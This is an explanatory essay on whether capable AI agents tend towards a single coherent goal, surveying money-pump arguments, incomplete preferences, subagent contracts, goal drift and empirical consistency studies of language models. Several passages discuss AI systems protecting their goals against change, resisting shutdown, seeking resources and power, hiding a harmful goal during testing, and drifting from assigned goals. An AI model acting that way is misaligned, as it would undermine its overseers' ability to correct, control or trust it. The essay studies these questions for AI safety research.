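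Other evidence suggests that better agents need fewer motivational shortcuts. The simulated worm-hunting bird gained nothing from a reward for variety once it could plan eight steps ahead. Rentschler and Roberts varied how much recent history their agents could use, measured in tokens, the small units a language model processes. They used a grid as well as the levers, and the agent had to find a goal on the grid while avoiding holes. The grid's layout stayed the same for about 30 attempts on average.

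| Memory in tokens | Score with three levers | Score on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

With enough memory, the agents explored well without a reward for exploring, but the grid task required far more memory than the lever task. An agent's size relative to its task seems to matter more than its size alone, so both sides could be right. A more capable agent can drop its shortcuts on old tasks but may need them again on harder ones.

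Even if capable agents always remain small compared with their world, it doesn't follow that their goals must shift. A salesperson who moves to a new city has to learn new streets and customers, but she can still want the same thing. Sutton himself regards having a goal as a central part of the mind. The trained agents in the lever experiment also kept learning without any change to their goal. They could explore each new set of levers because they had already learned how to explore. If an agent's methods of exploring no longer worked in a very strange world, it might get stuck like Norman and Clune's learners, and lasting curiosity could then be valuable.

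### Which agents the argument fits

The argument works best for simple agents, such as the worm-hunting bird with a poor memory, in environments that are too complex for them. Agents that are still learning to explore can be in the same position, as can agents like the one with a separate learner for each need. But an extra motive, such as the bird's liking for variety, is not necessarily inconsistent.

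The argument is weaker for agents that have good memories and already know how to explore, which are the agents the strong claim is about. They still benefit from switching between pursuits and still can't compute the best switches in most realistic environments. But they can learn to switch well while pursuing one goal, so the premise that they must acquire shifting motives is false.

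## Arguments that capable agents become coherent

A capable agent doesn't need shifting motives, but it might have them anyway. An AI system trained on thousands of different tasks could end up pursuing many unrelated goals, as animals do. Some AI researchers expect such inconsistency to disappear as systems become more capable. If they are right, the most capable agents will come closest to choosing according to one stable ranking of outcomes.

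### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument for this view is that agents with circular preferences lose money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could instead offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank lowers his pay by only $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because it pays $1,000 more.

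The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The academic pays to swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship, then the assistant for the associate, and then the associate for the full professorship again. He ends up with his original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

An academic who knows the dean's plan can sometimes avoid losing money. Suppose only the last swap costs money. He can foresee that if he becomes an associate professor, he will then pay to become a full professor. He would rather be an assistant professor than pay for the full professorship, so he makes the first swap, to assistant professor, and refuses the next.

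Gustafsson describes another version in which foresight doesn't help. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. Keep the full professorship for a $20 fee.
2. Take the associate professorship.
3. Take the assistant professorship.

If the academic refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship for free. But he knows he would accept the third offer, because he prefers assistant to full. He would therefore accept the second, because he prefers associate to assistant. At the start, he is therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, so he pays. With enough further offers, the dean could charge him more than $1 million.

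The forager that chooses in a circle because its food can vanish is safe from this trick, since it ranks its plans consistently.

AI researchers have built a broader argument on such examples. They argue that an agent risks avoidable losses unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They add that advanced AI systems will not accept such losses, and conclude that these systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

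### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the initials EJT, Thornley reviews the theorems cited for that premise and concludes that none of them supports it.

The main one is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions. Two are completeness, which rules out gaps in the ranking, and transitivity, which rules out circles. The others are:

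- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of A to a 50 per cent chance of B when the other 50 per cent brings the same result either way. The same holds for other probabilities.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

This theorem doesn't concern losses. Other theorems do, but they don't show that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to avoid losses. Dutch book arguments put limits on an agent's beliefs but not on its preferences. For example, someone who thinks rain and no rain each have a 60 per cent chance would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and always return $1. The complete class theorem does link avoiding losses to expected utility, but it assumes completeness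 and transitivity from the start. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which overlooked completeness.

Money pumps might still show that agents need to meet the four conditions. Gustafsson offers one for each condition except continuity, for which he has something close. However, Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The money pump against circular preferences doesn't, but an agent can avoid circular preferences without maximising expected utility.

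### Agents with gaps in their rankings

Being unable to rank a career in law against one in music is different from thinking them equally good. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. If a law firm adds a $1,000 bonus, someone who thought the careers equally good will now choose law, but someone who can't compare them may still be unsure.

This gap in her ranking could cost her money. Suppose she has the law job with the bonus and swaps it for a place in an orchestra, which she doesn't consider worse. She then swaps the orchestra for the same law job without the bonus. She has lost $1,000, although neither swap went against her preferences.

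Thornley replies that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up law with the bonus, she refuses law without it and stays in the orchestra.

Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she plans ahead. The rule could go against her preferences only by excluding one later option and leaving her with another that she likes less. It excludes an option only if that option is worse than the job with the bonus, so the one she likes less must also be worse than that job. But because she plans ahead, she gives up that job only if at least one later option is no worse, so she would not have given it up in this case.

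Gustafsson objects that she has no reason to follow the rule when she reaches the second choice. By then the bonus is gone whatever she does, and law without the bonus is no worse than the orchestra. He may be right about what is rational, but a prediction about AI depends on what agents will do. If training penalises avoidable losses, it could produce an agent that follows the rule without a reason at each step.

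The way developers collect training data might also fill gaps in a system's preferences. They often train AI systems on people's choices between two answers, and usually require a choice even when people can't compare the answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls this requirement a basic flaw, because it can make a fully rational person look like someone who makes mistakes. A system that learns from such data might acquire a complete ranking that the people never had.

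### A committee that signs a contract

Gaps can also arise when several parts of an agent must agree. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings, but they never swap one topping for the other, so no series of swaps can bring them back to where they started. Wentworth showed that such committees can reproduce any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options. He suggested that people resemble these committees more than they resemble agents with one utility function.

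Wentworth changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him that the committee's members could do better by signing a contract. In the new example, John and David value five pizzas as follows:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two people who share a pizza can both do better on average by giving up some of their vetoes over swaps. Suppose John ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy last, while David ranks anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom last. Each scores his first choice 3, his second 2 and his last 1, and vetoes any swap that would lower his score. They start half their evenings with mushroom and half with anchovy. Each evening a seller offers them one swap, either anchovy for their mushroom pizza or pepperoni for their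 anchovy one. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep the pizza they started with, and John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both give up these vetoes, John averages 2 and David 2.5.

The deal needs adjusting if the offers are less balanced. Suppose they start with mushroom on only 20 evenings in 100 and anchovy on the other 80. David would then lose by giving up his veto every time, because he would too often swap anchovy for pepperoni. But they can draw lots so that he gives it up only a quarter of the time. They then still eat anchovy on 80 evenings, and they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 20. John's average rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

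Wentworth concludes that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them, and that it becomes a utility maximiser if it keeps doing so. The argument depends on John and David expecting the same offers, because otherwise they may not find terms that suit them both. They must also be able to bind themselves to a contract and agree on how to share the gains. They have to plan ahead when they sign it, although their vetoes took no account of future offers. Wentworth notes that a designer or evolution could do this planning for them.

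The main disagreement appears in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, where one speaker thinks we can expect most real systems only to avoid money pumps, while the other expects competent systems to take every certain gain as well. John and David's vetoes never made them lose anything they already had, but did make them pass up a gain.

### Parts that undo each other's work

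Conflicting goals can waste effort even if nobody tries to exploit them. AI researchers use the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice turns a switch on, the werewolf turns it off, and both spend effort to end up where they started. Human Alice could chain up the werewolf, or the two could agree on a compromise and follow it all month. Either solution would make Alice more consistent.

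In another illustration, two ferrets steer one robot. One wants bagels, and the other wants to argue on an internet forum. The first sells the robot's phone for the price of three bagels. The second makes the robot drop a box of 100 bagels so that it can argue for five minutes. Both would get more of what they want if they cooperated.

Such a deal requires each part to foresee what the other will do, to care about what happens while the other is in control, and to have some way to enforce the agreement. Some of Rachlin and Green's pigeons learned by trial and error to use a key that removed a later temptation. The simulated agent that waited forever between a meal and a drink had no similar option.

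An AI system that can change its own program may be able to bind its future behavior more firmly than any animal can. But it also has to know its motives. A neural network's motives, if it has any, are spread across billions of numbers that neither the network nor its developers can easily interpret, so the system could misjudge them and make a change that suits none of them.

A compromise also doesn't always produce an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the robot can get either 100 bagels or 100 minutes of arguing each day, and the ferrets agree to make the smaller of their two expected amounts as large as possible. A coin toss between the options gives each ferret an expected 50, while either option for certain gives one of them nothing. So the robot prefers the coin toss to both of its possible results, which violates the independence axiom. The robot can still be coherent,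 because a single stable ranking of plans can explain its choices.

### How strong is the pressure?

Grace treats these arguments as evidence of pressure towards coherence, not proof that agents will become coherent. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may reform them, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Any behaviour, including this, fits some strange goal. But if the program's goal is for its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

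Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a reason to settle the argument and drive off. So an agent's internal state can matter even when its behaviour looks consistent.

Grace expects agents that become more coherent to keep roughly the goals they started with. For example, an agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a new interest. It would then waste less and pursue much the same goals more effectively.

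The pressure to become coherent is not overwhelming, since people have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. Even organisations that face strong competition tolerate some inconsistency. Suppose a company's three directors rank three plans from best to worst. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still let their boards vote this way, presumably because such cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other benefits.

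Circular preferences are hard to exploit in practice because the exploiter has to discover the circle, own the right goods and find an agent that keeps trading. Lying to the agent is often easier, and consistent preferences do not protect against lies. Developers may therefore gain more by teaching a system to detect fraud than by removing every circle in its preferences. They have most reason to remove the circles that cause losses in ordinary use.

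### Goals that protect themselves

Suppose a pill would make a pianist stop caring about music and love sailing instead. If music is all she wants, she will refuse the pill, because she would play less after taking it. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would likewise protect their goals, because a system would expect more progress on its current goal if its future self still pursued it.

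This explains why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it, but not how it got that goal. People became far more capable than other apes without a single fixed goal, and they often welcome changes in what they want.

Defenders of the argument answer that an agent can want a stable goal without already having one. If its goal changes every week, the agent can see each week that it would better achieve its current goal if that goal stopped changing. So every week it would want to make its current goal permanent, even though that goal would be different each time. When it first gains the power to do this, it might permanently keep whichever goal it has that week.

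However, this assumes that each weekly self cares about outcomes beyond its own week. An agent that wants only to finish today's work has no reason to control what it will want tomorrow. It also assumes that the agent controls its own development. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learning rule changes the agent after each round regardless of what it prefers. An agent that understood this might influence the changes through its behavior, but it would need to know a lot about its own training.

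An agent can also accept correction without changing its terminal goal. For example, an assistant might have the single goal of giving its user what she wants, but be unsure what that is. When she says she dislikes coffee, the assistant stops bringing it.

### Long tasks and the minds that do them

Long tasks may require coherence more directly. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the project for good. It will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it will finish 37 per cent of the time. Developers want systems that can complete long projects, so they have a strong reason to train them to stay on task.

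Some researchers accept this argument but think it applies to the process that completes a task and not necessarily to the agent within it. In the example, suppose a checker divides the project into 100 stages of ten steps and restarts any stage in which the agent strays. The agent still has a 1 per cent chance of straying at each step, so it completes a stage on about 90 per cent of attempts. If the checker catches every failure, the process reliably completes the project, and needs about 111 attempts at a stage on average, compared with 100 if the agent never strayed.

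A language model can also take part in many processes with different goals. It may repair software in one conversation and plan a wedding in another, staying on task in both. Its consistency within each conversation doesn't show that it pursues one goal across all of them. Similarly, a person who concentrates on winning throughout a game of chess may be very inconsistent about money or friendship.

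The chess player can also support the opposite argument. She shows that a mind with conflicting motives can contain a part that pursues one goal very consistently, and such a part might come to control everything the mind does. That is possible, but anyone making this argument has to explain why training would give one part so much control. Training a system on many unrelated tasks gives it practice in adopting whatever goal it is given, which could make a permanent goal of its own unnecessary.

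The distinction between a process and a mind would matter less for an agent that learned continually, like those Sutton and Javed hope to build, because it would have one long history instead of many separate conversations. If its work required plans lasting months, its training would have to maintain some goals for that long. Even then, the goals could come from the assignment and change with the next one, as when an employee spends two years building a bridge and then two years building a tunnel.

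### Values as learned habits

Shard theory is an alternative to the idea that an agent has one terminal goal. In this theory, a "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Shards form because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever activity inside the agent led to reward.

For example, a household robot might get reward for picking up dust and for coming when its owner calls. It could learn one habit that activates when it sees dust and another that activates when it hears her voice. Neither habit needs to refer to a clean and well-run house. If the owner calls while the robot is looking at dust, the robot follows the stronger habit.

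Supporters point out that evolution selected animals for reproduction, yet animals have many separate motives, such as the thirst of the mice that drank without needing water. This is weaker evidence about AI than about brains, because developers can select for different things than evolution did and train systems whose structures differ from those of brains.

A single ranking can still explain both habits if, for example, the robot always comes when its owner is in danger and otherwise finishes cleaning first. Its values would be inconsistent if the choice depended on something irrelevant, such as whether the dust was to its left or right. Shard theory makes such conflicts plausible but doesn't imply that they help the robot.

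### How scattered values might become one

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent with many such values might become more coherent. Systematisation happens when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who values honesty, loyalty and kindness for their own sake might decide that they all matter because they increase welfare. If she then values only welfare for its own sake, honesty changes from a terminal goal to an instrumental one, and she may start to lie whenever lying increases welfare.

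Ngo thinks simplicity, which favours one broad value that gives clear answers in new situations, conflicts with conservatism, which favours keeping the values the agent already has. People seem to systematise their moral views more than their tastes in food, and some people systematise more than others.

An AI system's values could become more systematic in two ways. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that apply widely, so ordinary training might replace several narrow values with a broader one. A more capable system might also think about how to resolve conflicts between its values, and later training could turn its conclusions into habits.

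Greater coherence could be good or bad. In Ngo's examples, a system that values human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might come to value benevolence in general, while one that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might come to value power. This change might happen only after deployment, because unfamiliar situations can reveal conflicts between values that never arose in training.

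A commenter on the post objects that an agent has no reason to give up its values. If it cares about three things and finds a simple rule that covers them, it can use the rule as a shortcut and go on caring about the three things. Someone who wants a gear to turn once a minute can learn how the whole machine works and still want the gear to turn once a minute.

Ngo replies that values are often less well defined than this. Two moral rules may conflict without specifying how to decide between them, and working out how to decide can change what the rules mean. The commenter answers that people do choose when their rules conflict, so they must already give each rule some weight. But their choices may depend on how the problem is described. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from several people to one, but would not push someone into its path to save the same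 number.

Training can also make values narrower. Ngo imagines a system that values acquiring all kinds of resources and is then trained in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money alone would get it just as much reward, so the broader value might disappear. Ngo calls this concretisation and suggests that it could sometimes replace a harmful broad goal with the helpful behaviour that training rewards.

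Systematisation could explain how a single goal might arise in the first place, which the argument about self-protecting goals does not. But Ngo acknowledges that the account is very speculative. He also expects early advanced systems to simplify their values less than people do, because artificial networks have more capacity and data and may have less need to economise.

### Would shifting goals make AI safer?

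Researchers who expect coherence worry that a capable system with the wrong goal would pursue it persistently and resist correction. Those who expect less coherent values are often more hopeful, because a system with many values might share some of ours, remain uncertain about what is right, and change its mind after a good argument.

Thornley has proposed making agents easier to switch off by leaving gaps in their preferences. If a system has no preference between shutting down now and shutting down later, and adding a small bonus to either option doesn't create one, it has little reason to use resources to prevent a shutdown. If Wentworth's contract argument is right, this plan could fail, because a system that filled in its gaps might start to prefer one shutdown time over another.

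An agent whose goals change would still have a reason to seek resources. Suppose a woman expects to want either a piano or a boat next year, with equal chances, and each costs $10,000. If she buys a piano now, there is a 50% chance that she won't want it, but if she has $10,000 next year, she can buy whichever she wants. An AI system with unpredictable goals would have a similar reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other systems.

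Conflict between an agent's goals might make it use its resources less effectively. The agent might also build a more coherent successor, though it could regret the result. For example, if the original prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor that ranks A first, B second, and C third would give something up to exchange C for A, which the original would consider a loss. A sufficiently capable system could still do great damage even if it pursued a goal for only a month.

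## How consistent today's AI systems are

If capable agents tend to become coherent, the strongest AI systems should already be more consistent than weaker ones. Researchers have tested this by asking language models the same questions repeatedly, offering them choices and giving them long tasks. A model can be consistent in one test and inconsistent in another. Few of the tests can show what, if anything, a model pursues for its own sake.

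### Do models repeat their mistakes?

An AI system could do harm by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by blundering in a different way each time. To find out which kind of failure is more common, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

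If a question has four options, we can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others. Squared bias is the squared distance from the model's average answer to the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance from each answer to that average.

| The model's answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
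| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right half the time, otherwise each wrong answer equally often | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues mostly used a different formula, based on the probability a model gives each option, but found similar patterns with this one.

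The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge or AI safety. In others, the model had to repair faulty software, and the researchers recorded which automatic checks each repair passed.

Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took. The pattern also held within single questions, so it can't be explained only by models usually reasoning for longer, and perhaps guessing more, on harder questions. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had more incoherent errors than attempts with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Long reasoning may not be the cause, since a model that gets confused might also reason for longer.

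The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

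The study grew out of a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. Separate groups of people ranked AI models, living things, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. The more intelligent one group judged something to be, the less coherent another group tended to judge it. This may partly be because simpler things are easier to describe as having one goal. A thermostat is easier to describe that way than Google, but Google is much better at achieving its goals.

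### What error incoherence leaves out

Error incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model's answers vary less. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.04, and its successor has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though variance fell and total error halved. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives a more extreme example, a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. That model would score almost 1 but hardly ever go wrong. The critic doubts that such a score should reassure anyone about the model's goals.

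Hägele and colleagues answer in a revised blog post about the study that they want to know what a model's errors look like, not how often it makes them. One of them also conceded to the critic that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts, and the paper now uses the narrower term "error incoherence".

This is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't support the study's broader suggestion that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. As the last row of the table shows, a model that makes one particular mistake in a tenth of its attempts scores 0.9, so a rare but systematic fault looks like random scatter. A system that hid a harmful goal during testing might show no fault.

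*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also disputes the results for model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The small models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

The study is only weak evidence about terminal goals. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital has a false belief rather than a wrong goal, and inconsistent answers don't show conflicting goals, just as a chess player's blunders don't. The safety questions are more relevant. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time, which is evidence against a stable wish to keep running, or at least against one that the model reports.

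Averaging several attempts makes errors less incoherent. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. For the old model above, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and the incoherence score from 0.5 to 0.2. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

### What models say they prefer

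In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required them to choose one from each pair. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, where the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Random choices would give 25 per cent. The larger the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices.

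Some of the resulting rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, first on a four-point scale that made it favour one side and then on a five-point scale with a neutral option. It ranked the countries unequally on the first scale but chose the neutral option for every pair on the second.

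The two results are compatible, because a model that values all lives equally is coherent too. A teacher who has to name a favourite pupil might always name the one who sits nearest. Her answers would rank the pupils consistently, even though she cares about them all equally. But the neutral answers could also be misleading, since developers may have trained GPT-4o to give them regardless of its other tendencies.

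Khan and colleagues also found that unimportant changes could alter the preferences of five leading models. When they reversed the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asked for an answer's number instead of its words, the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. When the models had to give reasons before rating cover letters for jobs, their preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural themes. It is difficult to explain preferences that depend on how a question is presented with a single stable ranking of outcomes.

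Models can also be inconsistent about how much things are worth. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model answers $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, it should also say that the second flight must become $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. The models' answers to these two kinds of question often disagreed, even after the researchers averaged many responses, so random variation was not the only cause. But the models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results don't show that their own goals conflict.

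### Choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose, because merely stating a preference has no consequences for a model. When the tasks were questions from the website Quora, more capable models made fewer circular choices, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A (a correlation of −0.67). For professional tasks, such as those of engineers or estate agents, there was no clear trend once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second.

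A habit of picking the first option can make a model choose in circles even if it has no preference between the tasks. The researchers randomised the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would choose in circles as often as one that chose at random. Wang and colleagues consider such choices incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the model, but picking the first option out of habit is not evidence of conflicting goals.

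The models also seemed to dislike tedious work. Wang and colleagues offered them a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was greater in more capable models. Training doesn't obviously explain this pattern, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The models may have picked it up from human writing, in which people often complain about dull jobs, but the researchers couldn't test this because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

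This resembles boredom, but the models made each choice at the start of a task, so the experiment could not show a model losing interest as it worked. A coherent agent could also have a lasting dislike of tedious tasks, because that is a stable preference.

A terminal goal should affect what an agent does as well as what it says. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes. The rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Other language models judged the texts without seeing these promises.

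| Instructions for the first text | Instructions for the second text | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the researchers urged them to, and worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful if they succeeded. So they could vary the quality of their work, and they did not ignore the sponsor. But the quality did not detectably depend on whether the sponsor would fund an outcome they ranked high or low. The models may not have believed that the sponsor was real, and their reaction to harmful causes may come from separate training. Still, this is the best evidence here that a model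 can rank outcomes coherently without having the goal of bringing about those it ranks high.

### Losing track of an assigned goal

A model may lose track of its instructions on long tasks. Arike and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one test, the fund's main goal was to reduce emissions, but the model first had to pursue profit until the fund was large enough. The researchers then measured how fully it returned to the main goal. If a model normally put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission shares but only 60 per cent after the profit phase, its drift score was 0.2.

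Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. Its only serious problem was that it often failed to sell the high-emission shares it already owned in the hardest version, in which emails and news articles also urged it to favour profit. It scored 0.72 for this kind of drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

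More capable models were not always more consistent. When the instructions simply gave profit as the goal and later messages argued for lower emissions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for two smaller models. Telling the models that profit was their only goal greatly reduced the drift.

To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues erased the record of the profit phase but left the shares and instructions in place. Longer profit phases then no longer led to more drift. In another test, they replaced the model's earlier responses with meaningless text, and models tended to drift more when there was more of this text. They infer that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though they call the second test only suggestive. A model that had adopted profit as a goal in itself would presumably still pursue it after the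 erasure, unless the new goal existed only in the record.

The more recent models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted direct pressure well. However, when they took over a weaker model's work, they often continued its drift, as GPT-5-mini did with the investment fund. A model's ability to put higher-ranking instructions first poorly predicted whether it would resist drift.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" more broadly, for any case in which a temporary subgoal displaces the task it was meant to serve. For example, an agent whose job is to check a team's answers may keep rejecting correct ones because it can't be completely certain of them. This wastes the team's effort even if no agent has acquired a new terminal goal.

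### Sticking with a bad approach

If capable agents need shifting motives, agents without them should get stuck, and today's agents often do. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model had 50 rounds to pass work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. The upper confidence bound rule, which gives a bonus to less familiar options, mostly settled on the better agent. The language models tended to commit to one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one.

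A short trial is unreliable even when one agent is much better than the other. Suppose the better agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 60 per cent. A model that tries each once, keeps the one that did better and chooses at random after a tie will end up with the worse agent 40 per cent of the time. Occasional later checks would correct many of these mistakes.

Similar problems appear in harder tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyzes 47 failed attempts by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at long tasks in which it had to work out the rules of its environment. In 38 of them, the model settled too early on a poor strategy. In 27, it found useful information but later failed to use it, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions after feedback that they did not work. Some attempts had more than one of these faults.

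One likely reason is that developers usually train agents to complete tasks in as few steps as possible. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), this gives agents too little incentive to explore, and the lack of exploration limits their understanding of an environment more than their ability to retrieve stored information does. Norman and Clune's agents had a similar problem when training taught them to always take the guaranteed reward.

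More exploration does not always help. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore three environments for up to 100 steps before giving them a task. Agents that explored badly could do worse on the task than if they had started it immediately.

*APEX* (2026) describes a remedy for agents that improve at first and then keep repeating a narrow set of strategies. The agent keeps a map of the intermediate steps that could lead to success, which helps it notice and try routes it has neglected. Its task stays the same, so these failures show that agents need to switch approaches more skilfully rather than change goals. Language models have also become good at complex work such as software engineering despite exploring poorly, which counts against the claim that every capable agent needs restlessness.

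### Do models try to preserve their goals?

If a model tried to keep its goals from changing, that would be stronger evidence that it has lasting goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike reversals of its strongest preferences, which fits Omohundro's argument that advanced AI would protect its goals. The researchers note that this doesn't show models resist such changes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason for caution, since a model's stated preferences may have little influence on its behaviour.
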